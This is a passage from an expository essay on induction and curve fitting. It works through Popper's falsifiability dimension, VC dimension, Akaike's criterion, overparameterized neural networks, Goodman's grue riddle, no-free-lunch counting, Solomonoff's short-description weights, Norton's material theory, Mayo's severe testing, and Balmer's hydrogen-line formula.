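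This result depends on the assumption of equal shares. Wrinch and Jeffreys would give the 100 lines a much larger combined share, which the probability calculus allows. Equal shares also make it impossible to learn from readings what to expect next. If every possible sequence of readings is equally probable, the readings at x = 1, 2 and 3 leave every value at x = 4 exactly as probable as it was before. This would not have troubled Popper, who thought that evidence never makes a universal law more probable and that scientists don't aim at probability.

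Wrinch and Jeffreys must then explain why simple laws deserve the larger share. Newton and Einstein thought that nature is simple, but scientists in other fields are less sure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the biologist Francis Crick's warning that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler theories, "can be a very dangerous implement in biology". It also quotes a group of earth scientists who found little evidence that simple accounts are more often true.

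Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, suggests that scientists call a type of formula simple when it has often worked before. Straight lines have worked in every quantitative science, so they seem very simple. Sines and cosines now seem simple to electrical engineers because they have described so many oscillations. On this view, judgements of simplicity summarise experience and can change as science changes. They depend little on the number of parameters. Biologists who study salmon growth, for instance, compare formulas that have the same number of parameters but don't look equally simple.

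Bonk's suggestion fits how people choose formulas in practice, and it gives the engineer a reason to expect a particular value at x = 4. If she is measuring the stretch of a metal spring, the long record of metal springs following straight lines is relevant evidence. But that record consists of tested cases, so Hume's argument applies to it. The record will also mislead her if her material behaves more like rubber.

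### Three points can refute an ellipse

Popper miscounts the dimension of the claim that a planet moves in an ellipse. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2005), in *Popper, Falsification and the VC-dimension*, point out that no ellipse passes through three points on a straight line. Three such positions would therefore refute the claim, so by Popper's own definition it has dimension two, not five. Allowing for measurement error raises the dimension only to three. Three positions almost in line could then lie on a very long ellipse, but four positions can still rule out every ellipse, for example if one is well inside the triangle formed by the other three.

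The same reasoning applies to circles and parabolas, so ellipses, circles and parabolas all have the same dimension. Popper can still say that circles are easier to refute than ellipses, because every circle is an ellipse, and he lets this kind of comparison decide when it disagrees with dimension. But it can't rank circles against parabolas, which is one of the things he wanted dimension to do. The problem doesn't affect the table of polynomials, because a polynomial with n coefficients can pass through any n readings at different values of x.

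Vladimir Vapnik, one of the three, had developed a related measure, the VC dimension, with Alexey Chervonenkis for the mathematical theory of learning from data. It applies to classifiers, rules that sort cases into two groups, marked here + and −. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number n for which the family can sort some set of n points in every possible way.

A straight line in a plane can mark the points on one side + and those on the other −. Three points that form a triangle can be marked in eight ways, and for each of them some line puts the + points on one side and the − points on the other. No set of four points has such a line for every marking. If the four are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore three.

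Popper's dimension for the same family is two. A line can separate any two points, but not three points in a row marked +, −, +. The figures differ because Popper's definition requires that the family can sort every set of d points in every way, while VC dimension requires this for only one set of n points. The gap grows in spaces with more dimensions. For flat boundaries in a space of m dimensions, Corfield and colleagues give a VC dimension of m + 1, but Popper's figure stays at two.

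They illustrate this with the claim that a flat boundary in a space of weight, height and waist size can separate men from women. Flat boundaries in this space have a VC dimension of four. Suppose a researcher has measured a woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist, and a man of 70 kg and 170 cm with a 90 cm waist. A woman of 80 kg and 180 cm with a 100 cm waist would refute the claim, because the three cases lie on a straight line with the man in the middle. A follower of Popper would look for such a woman. Vapnik's theory applies to a researcher who takes cases as they come. It gives a probabilistic guarantee of how accurate a classifier that has done well on a large sample will be on further cases from the same source, and the guarantee is stronger when the VC dimension is low.

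VC dimension also shows how misleading the number of parameters can be. Classifiers that mark x as + if sin(bx) is positive and − if it is negative have only one parameter, b, and Popper mentions sine oscillations as an example of a simple law. With b = π, the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are all marked +. Adding 10π to b changes the mark at 0.1 to −, adding 100π changes the mark at 0.01, and adding 1000π changes the mark at 0.001. With b = 101π, for instance, the three sines are about 0.31, −0.03 and 0.31, so the marks are +, −, +.

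All eight markings are possible in this way, and the same method works for any number of points if each is a tenth of the one before. The VC dimension of this one-parameter family is therefore infinite. Corfield and colleagues say that the method works for any finite set of points, but this is incorrect, since no value of b makes sin(bx) positive at x = 1, 2 and 4 and negative at x = 3.

Sometimes it isn't clear how many parameters a formula has. Bonk asks whether a·b/r² has two parameters or, if one treats the product a·b as a single number, only one. One number is enough to fit the curve, but in Newton's law of gravitation, a and b would stand for the masses of two bodies.

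### Akaike's criterion

Real readings contain errors, and this gives a different reason for counting parameters. A curve with many parameters can follow the errors as well as the underlying relation, so it fits the readings closely and then does worse on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting. In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how much a good fit exaggerates a formula's accuracy. His criterion is

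AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the actual readings (or probability density, for continuous quantities) according to the best-fitting member of the family. Akaike showed that with plenty of data and a family not too far from the truth, ln L overestimates the fitted curve's log-likelihood on a fresh set of readings by about k on average. Subtracting k corrects for this. Multiplying by −2 is a convention that makes lower scores better.

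Suppose someone fits a straight line and a quintic (a polynomial of degree 5) to the same readings. The line has three parameters, which are its slope, its intercept and the size of the random errors, so k = 3, and its ln L is −12. The quintic has six coefficients plus the size of the errors, so k = 7, and its ln L is −10.5.

| | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | −12 | 6 + 24 = 30 |
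| Quintic | 7 | −10.5 | 14 + 21 = 35 |

The quintic must fit at least as well as the line, because every line is a quintic with some coefficients equal to zero. Here it makes the readings about 4.5 times as probable as the line does. To get the better score, however, its four extra parameters would have to raise ln L by more than 4, to above −8, which would make the readings more than about 55 times as probable. The criterion therefore favours the line.

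Forster and Sober (1994) used Akaike's result to argue that data can guide the choice of a curve's form, which traditional accounts had left to initial probabilities, simplicity or a background theory. If the aim is accurate prediction, fewer parameters are an advantage because they reduce overfitting, and this argument doesn't assume that nature is simple. Bonk replies that it vindicates simplicity only if simplicity is the number of parameters, which nobody has shown. The reply is fair, but someone who only wants good predictions can use the criterion without appealing to simplicity.

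The contrived family from earlier is a bigger problem. The families y = mx and y = m[x + ½(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)] fit equally well however many readings the engineer takes at x = 1, 2 and 3, and they have the same number of parameters. They therefore get the same score, and the criterion doesn't determine whether to set the dial to 8 or 14.

The criterion estimates accuracy only on new readings of the same kind, taken at much the same values of x. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, note that this is often the wrong quantity to estimate when people want predictions at other values. They propose two replacements that can also handle interpolation and extrapolation.

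Suppose the true law is the earlier curve with c = 0.01, which is almost indistinguishable from y = 2x between x = 1 and x = 3 but differs from it by about 5 at x = 10. Given twenty readings between 1 and 3 with typical errors of 0.1, the line will usually have the better score. This is the right result for predicting further readings in that range, even though the line is not the true law. At x = 10, however, the line is wrong by about fifty times the typical error, despite its better score. A cubic fitted to the same readings would probably be much further off, even though it has the correct form, because these readings hardly constrain the coefficient of x³.

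### Networks with more parameters than data

Modern neural networks appear to break the rule against having too many parameters. A neural network is a formula whose adjustable parameters, called weights, can far outnumber the examples used to fit it. Such networks often fit their examples perfectly and still make good predictions on held-out data, which are used only for testing. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call this combination benign interpolation.

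In 2017, Zhang and colleagues published an experiment in which they replaced the labels in a standard collection of images with random ones, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "ship". Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did badly on held-out images, since there was no pattern to learn. The same kinds of network did well on held-out images when fitted to the correct labels, even after the experimenters switched off the usual methods for preventing overfitting.

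In Popper's terms, the claim that some setting of the weights fits these examples was hardly falsifiable, because some setting would have fit almost any labels. The perfect fit was therefore no evidence for the network. The fitted network, however, assigns one label to each new image, so any held-out image could falsify it.

As networks and some other kinds of model gain parameters, their error on held-out data first falls and then rises, as the theory of overfitting predicts. The error peaks around the size at which the model can only just fit all the training examples. With still more parameters it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

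The usual explanation is that many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and the fitting procedure tends to end at a simple one. This has been proved for linear formulas. For example, suppose the formula is y = ux₁ + vx₂, with weights u and v, and the only example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and y = 5. Any weights with u + 2v = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The standard procedure, gradient descent, starts from u = v = 0 and repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Each step changes v by twice as much as u, so the procedure ends at (1, 2). This perfect fit has the smallest sum of squares, u² + v² = 5. For a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it predicts y = 1.

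Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that fitting procedures have such tendencies but think that calling them a preference for simplicity hides a gap in the justification. In the older theory, a theorem connects a property of the whole family, such as a low VC dimension, with reliable prediction. Small weights are a property of one member, and the philosophers found no comparable theorem for single members. Which member counts as simple also depends on how one writes the formula down. If x₂ in the example above is recorded in a unit twice as large, the example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Gradient descent then ends at (2.5, 2.5), and the change of unit alone moves the prediction for the same new case from 1 to 2.5.

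These results are consistent with the older theorems, which give conditions that guarantee good predictions whatever the source of the cases is like. A family of formulas too flexible for the guarantee may still predict well in favourable circumstances. Akaike's criterion also remains useful for choosing between a line and a quintic, where there are far more readings than parameters. But the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how a fitted formula will perform, since a sine with one parameter can fit every marking of a suitable set of points, and a network with far more weights than examples can predict well.

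What makes the circumstances favourable is still an open question. One proposal is that the world is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt this as a general claim. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Sterkenburg and colleagues also discuss more local explanations, such as Batterman and Woodward's argument that photographs of the real world share particular statistical regularities, which deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and colleagues found that a bias towards simple functions suits images but can be wrong for data in tables. If explanations of this kind are right, someone who fits a large network to a new kind of data has to find out whether the data have a structure that suits it, and a perfect fit to the examples would not show this.

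## Dealing with rivals that differ only at untested values

The engineer has to set a machine for x = 4 and has readings of 2, 4 and 6 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a colleague suggests a different formula: y = 2x everywhere except at x = 4, where y is 14. This is the hardest form of the preference objection. The colleague's formula is falsifiable, because a single reading at x = 4 could refute it. It has also passed every test that y = 2x has passed, because it gives the same values at x = 1, 2 and 3. Past refutations therefore can't separate the two formulas, and counting adjustable parameters can't either, since neither formula has any.

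Most people would call the exception a trick. They are probably right, but it is hard to explain why without assuming something about x = 4.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In his example, every emerald that people examine before some future time t is green. He calls a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

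Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so if observed cases support a generalisation, they support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two generalisations disagree about every emerald that nobody examines before t, since the second implies that it is blue. No stone has to change colour for the second to be true, because an emerald first dug up after t could have been blue all along.

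We can't choose "green" over "grue" for predictions just because the definition of "grue" contains a date, since which word needs a date depends on the words we start with. Goodman shows this by calling a thing "bleen" if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define a thing as green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen. In that language, "green" is the more complicated word, with a date in its definition.

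One can do the same with the engineer's formulas by defining a quantity z that equals y except at x = 4, where z = y − 6.

| x | y = 2x, measured in y | rival, measured in y | y = 2x, measured in z | rival, measured in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Measured in z, the rival is the plain formula z = 2x, and the engineer's formula needs an exception at x = 4.

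An experimenter may object that the gauge shows y, and that nobody sells a gauge for z. This is better than the reply about words because it appeals to a fact about instruments. A gauge for z would need a part that detects x, which an ordinary gauge lacks. But the experimenter has used the gauge only at x = 1, 2 and 3, so the belief that it works the same way at x = 4 also goes beyond the readings.

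The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* describes an earlier version that Goodman published in 1946. Someone draws one marble a day from a bowl for 99 days, ending on VE Day, and every marble is red. Let S mean "drawn by VE Day and red, or drawn later and not red". All 99 marbles are S. A rule based only on the form of the sentences therefore predicts both that marble 100 is red and that it is S, which means it isn't red.

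The problem can arise without dates, as the rival at x = 4 shows, although some philosophers have blamed it on the date. The marbles also show why we can't justify a prediction just by saying that the future will resemble the past. This is false if it means resemblance in every respect, since marble 100 isn't drawn by VE Day, and trivially true if it means resemblance in some respect, whatever colour the marble turns out to be. Goodman's riddle is the problem of saying which respects matter.

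### Counting the functions that fit

So far we have considered only one rival. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count all the functions that fit a set of observations when there are finitely many inputs and outputs. Suppose a function assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n possible inputs, and an observer has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. Then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and for any unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these give each possible output.

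The observations fix m of the n outputs. Each of the remaining n − m outputs can take any of k values, so k^(n − m) functions fit the observations. Fixing the output at one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 outputs open, and these can be filled in k^(n − m − 1) ways, whichever value was fixed.

In their worked case, n and k are both 19, and the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The observer has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion, that fit these observations. Of these, 19¹⁵, or about 15 quintillion, give f(0) = 0, and exactly as many give each of the other values from 1 to 18.

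Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0 at x = 0. The formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the data equally well when each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 19, a number from 0 to 18. At x = 0 it gives −352, whose remainder is 9. Family size gives no reason to prefer either formula, since the straight lines a + bx and the family x³ − 4x² + bx + a both have 19² = 361 members.

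Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. Any rule for guessing f(0) from the three observations must make the same guess for all 288 quintillion functions, because the observations are the same for all of them, so it is right for exactly one in 19. If a rule does better than that on some of the functions, it must do worse on others.

Solving earlier problems doesn't reduce the number of functions that are possible in the next one. Suppose the observer has completely solved a hundred such problems and found a straight line every time. Any of the 19¹⁹ possible functions could still be the answer to the next problem, because each is consistent with the hundred earlier answers. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this counting version of Hume's argument about track records by applying the same theorem to the whole list of problems, treated as one large function whose input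 is the problem's number and whose output is its complete solution.

They also apply it to evolution, using an enormous imaginary population of creatures, each born with some function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Each day brings one input, and only creatures whose output equals the input survive. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start and the fourth day brings a new input, only one in 19 of the survivors gets through that day, the same fraction as if there had been no earlier selection.

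### What equal weights assume

Getting from "one in 19 of the functions gives f(0) = 0" to "the chance that f(0) = 0 is one in 19" requires assuming that all the functions are equally probable. The count alone therefore doesn't show that learning from experience is impossible, though people sometimes take the theorem to show this.

This is a strong assumption because it makes the outputs independent of one another, so observations at 4, 8 and 11 can't help predict the output at 0. Someone who knew nothing about the function wouldn't know that its outputs were independent.

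The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to build a logic of induction around 1950 and showed how much depends on the weights assigned to the possibilities. Three emeralds that can each be green or blue have eight possible combinations. If each combination has a probability of 1/8 and the first two stones are green, only green-green-green and green-green-blue remain. These are equally probable, so the chance that the third stone is green is 1/2, the same as at the start.

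Carnap preferred to give equal weight to the number of green stones. Three, two, one and none each get 1/4, and combinations with the same number share that weight. Green-green-green then has 1/4, while green-green-blue has only 1/12, because it shares with two other arrangements. After two green stones, the chance of a third is

(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

With these weights, the observer learns from experience. Both sets of weights obey the rules of probability, and the observations can't decide between them.

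Carnap's recipe permits learning, but grue is a problem here too, because what one learns depends on the words one starts with. Suppose someone examines the first two emeralds before t and the third after it, and applies the recipe to the number of grue stones instead of green ones. Green-green-blue now counts as three grue stones and gets 1/4, and green-green-green gets 1/12. The chance that the third stone is green after two green ones falls from 3/4 to 1/4.

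The theorem shows that every prediction at an untested value relies on something besides the readings, but it does not give the sceptic a proof that all predictions are hopeless. Replies to Goodman differ over what else these predictions rely on.

### Familiar words and ad hoc exceptions

Goodman's own solution was to prefer predictions that use "better entrenched" words, meaning words that have been used more often in past predictions. "Green" has appeared in a great many and "grue" in almost none, so he preferred the prediction that uses "green." The engineer's y is likewise an entrenched quantity, and z isn't.

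Goodman didn't think this guaranteed a true prediction. He wrote that a valid inductive argument can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and that its validity depends partly on what he called "right categorization" (Goodman, 1984). A way of sorting things is neither true nor false, but using the wrong one makes an induction invalid even if its conclusion is true.

This describes fairly accurately what people do, but it assumes that existing habits of classification are good ones, and a sceptic wants a reason to believe that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it comes very close to saying that the right words to project are the ones we do project. A community that had always said "grue" could defend its own predictions in the same way. Entrenchment also has trouble with rivals that contain no strange words. The formula y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) uses only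 addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are as entrenched as anything in science.

Popper had a rule against ad hoc exceptions, meaning ones that lead to no new test. In section 20 of his book, he allows an extra hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more falsifiable. The clause "except at x = 4, where y is 14" doesn't do this, because both formulas forbid every reading but one at x = 4 (8 for y = 2x, 14 for the rival). The rule therefore seems to reject the exception. But if we start with the rival, adding "except at x = 4, where y is 8" gives the engineer's formula, and the rule rejects that exception too. Popper also designed the rule for theories that face contrary evidence, and neither formula does.

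In a note he added to the chapter on simplicity in 1972, Popper says that one can compare the testability of two theories only if they are meant to solve at least some of the same problems. He concedes that ad hoc hypotheses "cannot be compared in this way". Degrees of testability therefore can't show that the exception at x = 4 is worse than the plain formula, and one has to know already which of them is ad hoc.

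The rule is still useful to a working scientist, who would otherwise have to consider endless exceptions that nobody has a reason to propose. In section 82 Popper writes that nothing is easier than constructing theories compatible with the accepted reports. But the rule doesn't imply that y will be 8 at x = 4, and Popper never intended it to.

### Deutsch's demand for an explanation

In *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch (1997) argues that Popper's approach can do more than this. He presents the argument as a conversation at the top of the Eiffel Tower between "David" and a "crypto-inductivist", his name for someone who rejects inductive reasoning but thinks its failure leaves a gap in the foundations of science. David won't jump, because the accepted theory of gravity predicts that the fall would kill him. The crypto-inductivist says that past experiments fit infinitely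 many theories. David replies that only theories somebody has proposed count as rivals, since nobody can act on a theory that no one has thought of. The crypto-inductivist then proposes that the accepted theory is correct except when David jumps from a height that ought to kill him, in which case he floats.

David's complaint is that this theory adds an exception to an existing explanation without explaining the exception. The exception solves no problem and spoils the original explanation. If gravity is the curvature of spacetime, something must hold David up, and every answer about how it behaves creates new difficulties. Does it also hold up his clothes, or a heavy weight in his hands? If the Earth moved downwards, would he follow at once, before a light signal could reach him?

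The crypto-inductivist then borrows an argument from Goodman. In a language with the verb "x-fall", which means "float" for David and "fall" for everything else, the new theory is simply that all unsupported objects x-fall. David answers that rewording the theory doesn't remove the strange fact. People who spoke this language would still know that x-falling killed them but not him. They would want to know why, and physicists would be eager to test it by experiment.

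This answers the point about words well, because the questions an anomaly raises remain even when a difference in vocabulary hides it. The crypto-inductivist also objects that if we can use a preference for good explanations to predict the future, it is a principle of induction under another name. David replies that this preference includes no claim that the future resembles the past. He adds that such a claim would be useless anyway, because each theory of gravity implies, in its own way, that the future resembles the past.

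That reply shows that the principle isn't the old one, but not that it is true. David says that theories with unexplained anomalies are less likely to make true predictions, and he calls this a principle of rationality. But before the dialogue starts, Deutsch concedes that a bad explanation may be true and that no valid reasoning can prove this even unlikely. A sceptic can ask why theories that explain things well should be more likely to make true predictions, and the only answer in the dialogue is that this is how rational argument works.

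Deutsch's argument faces a more practical difficulty with an experimental formula, which by definition comes from fitting measurements. The theory of gravity includes an explanation that the exception would spoil. The formula y = 2x may have no explanation, and then the versions with and without the exception are equally unexplained. Dolbear's cricket formula was in this position in 1897. To use the argument, the engineer would first have to find out something about why y depends on x.

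### Giving more weight to short descriptions

Another approach is to replace equal weights with weights that favour short descriptions. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed doing this with computer programs. Each program that could produce the data gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight.

A program for the rival has to compute 2x, check whether x is 4, and return 14 if it is. If this program is 20 bits longer than one that only computes 2x, the rival's weight is 2²⁰ (about a million) times smaller. Both programs fit the three readings, so the readings don't change this ratio.

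The rivals with a single exception can together weigh far less than the plain formula, even though there are infinitely many values at which to put the exception, because most of these values take many bits to write down. Suppose a program needs 10 bits to announce an exception, followed by a code for the value of x and the output there, and no such code is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of these codes add up to at most 1. All the programs with a single exception together then weigh at most 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, as much as the plain one.

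This is an elegant answer to the count of 288 quintillion functions, and it makes the assumption explicit. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of programming language. In a language that has z built in, the program for y = 2x is the one that needs an exception. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and point out that one can present any set of weights as a preference for short descriptions by choosing a code that gives the favoured cases short names.

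They solve this by giving up on absolute simplicity and measuring length relative to what the observer already knows. Someone who has the complete text of *Hamlet* on a computer can point to it with a short command, while someone without it has to write out the whole play. They then prove that another method can outperform a Solomonoff-type predictor with access to this knowledge only to the extent that the method's own code already contains information about the data. If a method that predicts 14 at x = 4 turns out to be right, its code already contained that information.

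The theorem guarantees how well the predictor does compared with other methods, but it allows some mistakes. If y is 14 at x = 4, the predictor will almost certainly get that reading wrong, so the guarantee may not help an engineer who needs only that reading. The predictor also can't be run in full, because no computer program can work out which programs eventually produce an answer. Solomonoff's approach therefore works best as a standard for judging practical methods. A sceptic can still ask why the world should suit observers who favour whatever is short by their own standards.

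### Norton's facts about the domain

John Norton thinks that searching for a general rule is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he argues that facts about the subject matter justify each inductive inference, and that appeals to simplicity are shorthand for these facts.

His example is a line of bird prints on a beach, left, right, left, right. One bird probably made them, but a left-legged bird could have hopped along the sand with a right-legged bird hopping after it, or a flock of one-legged birds could have touched down once each in perfect order. People reject these alternatives because they know that one-legged birds are rare. One bird is also the simplest explanation, but it would still be the simplest further along the beach, where dozens of tracks cross each other in all directions. Hardly anyone would believe that a single bird made all those tracks, because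 people know that flocks are common.

Similarly, the emeralds' green comes mainly from traces of chromium in the crystal, and nothing known about chromium makes its colour depend on when somebody first looks at it. This is a reason to expect green stones after t, whether or not "green" is a simple word.

Norton also discusses a kind of experimental formula, the chart that Moody published in 1944 for the flow of liquids through pipes. It summarises many experiments, and engineers use it to find the loss of pressure for combinations of speed, density, viscosity, pipe diameter and roughness that nobody has measured. This works only if two claims about fluids are true, namely that the chart includes every quantity that affects the loss of pressure and that its curves are correct between the measured points.

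Such facts can also support an exception. As flow in a pipe gets faster, it changes from smooth to turbulent, and the friction departs sharply from the rule for smooth flow. An engineer who had measured only slow flows would be wrong to dismiss a rival formula just because it had a contrived-looking jump. She could not have predicted where the jump would occur from any of the general rules.

Facts about the domain also matter for neural networks that recognise images. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, identify the regularities in photographs that such networks use. Brightness usually changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges, and this pattern looks much the same at different scales. They say the same networks may fail to learn from data without such structure. The no-free-lunch theorem covers every possible labelling of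 the images, including labellings that have nothing to do with objects, and the labellings of real photographs are a tiny and unusual part of that collection.

Of these accounts, Norton's gives the engineer the most useful advice, because it leads her to examine the machine. It doesn't refute Hume. "Chromium makes emeralds green whatever the date" is a universal claim that people have checked in finitely many cases, and one can invent a grue-like rival for it too. We believe it because of further facts about atoms and light, which need support of their own. Still, someone who doubts the formula at x = 4 must now also doubt some specific fact about the machine, which the engineer can often check separately.

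### Testing at the named value

If the engineer has time for one more measurement, she may not need any of these arguments, because she can measure at the value the colleague named. If the gauge shows 8.00 and is accurate to 0.05, the rival that gives 14 is false, whatever language it is stated in and however entrenched its words are.

The colleague can then move the exception to x = 4.5, or to x = 4.01. In the case with 19 inputs, finding that f(0) = 0 removes 18 out of every 19 remaining functions. This leaves about 15 quintillion, which again divide equally over the possible outputs at the next input. The process ends after nineteen observations, because they determine the function completely, but it never ends when the input is a dial that can turn to any position.

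Passing the new test doesn't in itself make a formula trustworthy elsewhere. Suppose someone picks functions at random from those that fit the first three observations and keeps only one that also gives the right outputs at two new inputs. About one in 361 will pass, so a few hundred attempts will probably produce one that does. That function still has only a 1 in 19 chance of being right at any sixth input. Passing is stronger evidence if there was some reason to propose the function before testing it.

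Some rivals differ from the formula only after it is too late to test them. The colleague may accept today's reading but suggest that from tomorrow morning y will be 14 at x = 4. No measurement the engineer makes tonight can count against this, and she has to set the dial tomorrow. She can only ask what in the machine would change overnight. If the colleague can name something, such as a cold spell that would stiffen the oil, it is worth cooling the machine tonight and taking another reading. If not, the engineer should set the dial to 8.

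## Choosing which new values to test

The engineer knew to measure at x = 4 because her colleague named that value. Usually nobody names one, and she has time for only a few of the infinitely many readings she could take. She could measure again at x = 2, but y = 2x and all its cubic rivals give 4 there, so the result couldn't help her choose between them. How well a new reading tests the formula depends on what she would probably have seen if the formula were false.

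Popper thought only serious attempts at refutation count. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, quotes his advice to look for faults "where these might be expected in the light of all our knowledge". Popper also wrote that the demand for sincere attempts "cannot be formalized". Mayo thinks we can say more, because a sincere tester may still use a test that misses most errors. In her definition, a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the claim were false.

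Mayo (2024) gives the example of a student, Isaac, whose readiness for college is in question. A good mark in an exam on the last two years of high school is evidence that he is ready, because few unprepared students could get one. Most unprepared students could pass an exam meant for twelve-year-olds, so passing it would be very weak evidence. Mayo also states, as a minimum requirement, that we have no evidence for a claim if nobody has done much that would have exposed its flaws.

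### How easily a false formula could pass

Suppose the engineer suspects that y is 8.5 at x = 4, where the formula y = 2x gives 8. She has two gauges with normally distributed errors. The standard deviation is 0.77 for the cheap gauge and 0.14 for the good one. With either gauge, she will pass the formula if the reading is within 1.96 standard deviations of 8, which happens 95% of the time if the formula is right.

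If the true value is 8.5, the formula still passes about 90% of the time with the cheap gauge, but only about 5% of the time with the good one. To compare the two tests, imagine 200 machines, 100 where y is 8 at x = 4 and 100 where it is 8.5.

| Gauge | Readings that pass | Passes among 100 machines with y = 8 | Passes among 100 machines with y = 8.5 | Share of passes where the formula is right |
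|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 6.49 to 9.51 | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Good | 7.73 to 8.27 | 95 | 5 | 95% |

The formula was right for 50% of the machines to begin with, so a pass with the cheap gauge adds little to what the engineer already knew. The last column depends on equal numbers of the two kinds of machine, and Mayo would not read it as the probability that the formula holds for a particular machine. In her account, the 90% and the 5% describe the tests. She thinks it is a fallacy to treat the share of true hypotheses in a collection as the probability of a single hypothesis drawn from it.

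A severe test for one kind of error can be useless for another. At x = 4, the rival curve with c = 0.01 gives 8.06 and y = 2x gives 8. If the rival is true, y = 2x will still pass about 93% of the time, even with the good gauge. At x = 10, the rival gives 25.04 and y = 2x gives 20, so either gauge would almost certainly expose the error. Moving the reading from x = 4 to x = 10 therefore helps far more than buying a better gauge.

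Mayo's main complaint about Popper is that his account can't supply figures like the 90% and the 5%. As she describes it, a theory does well in Popper's account if it fits a result that its existing rivals don't predict. But the theory may be false in ways nobody has thought of, and some of those would fit the result too, so even the best-tested theory so far might have been tested very little.

*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* raises a similar difficulty for Mayo, arguing that a single result can test two rival hypotheses equally severely and so count as good evidence for both. For instance, a reading of 8 at x = 4 fits both y = 2x and y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4). The engineer can avoid this difficulty by claiming less. With the good gauge, the reading severely tests the claim that y is within 0.5 of 8 at x = 4, but not the claim that y = 2x everywhere, because many false formulas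 would have passed. This fits Mayo's practice of asking about a specified flaw, and her criticism of people who accept a whole theory after testing a small part of it.

### Balmer's hydrogen lines

Hot hydrogen gives out light at separate wavelengths, which appear as lines in its spectrum. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured four of them accurately. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that fitted all four:

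λ = 364.56 m²/(m² − 4) nm.

Here λ is the wavelength in nanometres and m is a whole number of 3 or more. For m = 3 the formula gives 364.56 × 9/5, or 656.21 nm, the wavelength of the red line.

For m = 7, Balmer's formula gives a wavelength of 396.97 nm. Balmer wrote that he had not known of such a line when he found the formula. Eduard Hagenbach, a physicist in Basel, then told him that astronomers had already measured this line and several others further into the ultraviolet. William Huggins had photographed them in the light of white stars.

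| m | Formula (nm) | Measured before 1885 (nm) | Modern value (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 (Ångström) | 656.28 |
| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 (Ångström) | 486.13 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 (Ångström) | 434.05 |
| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 (Ångström) | 410.17 |
| 8 | 388.86 | 388.75 (Huggins) | 388.91 |
| 9 | 383.50 | 383.40 (Huggins) | 383.54 |
| 10 | 379.75 | 379.50 (Huggins) | 379.79 |
| 16 | 370.35 | 369.90 (Huggins) | 370.39 |

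Some of these matches were better tests than others. Near m = 8 the formula's lines are more than 5 nm apart, and Huggins's reading was 0.11 nm from one of them. A wavelength picked at random in that region would come so close only about 3% of the time. Near m = 16 the lines are less than 1 nm apart, so almost any reading would have been near one of them. Huggins's figure was closer to the formula's value for m = 17, 369.68 nm. A severe test of the formula at this end of the series required better measurements. Modern values agree with the formula there as well as they do for the red line. They are all about 0.01% above the formula's values because Ångström's standard of length was slightly off. Changing the formula's constant from 364.56 to 364.60 removes the difference.

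The formula also led to lines far outside the range of Ångström's four. The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg wrote it in terms of 1/λ:

1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/m²), where R = 4/364.56 per nm.

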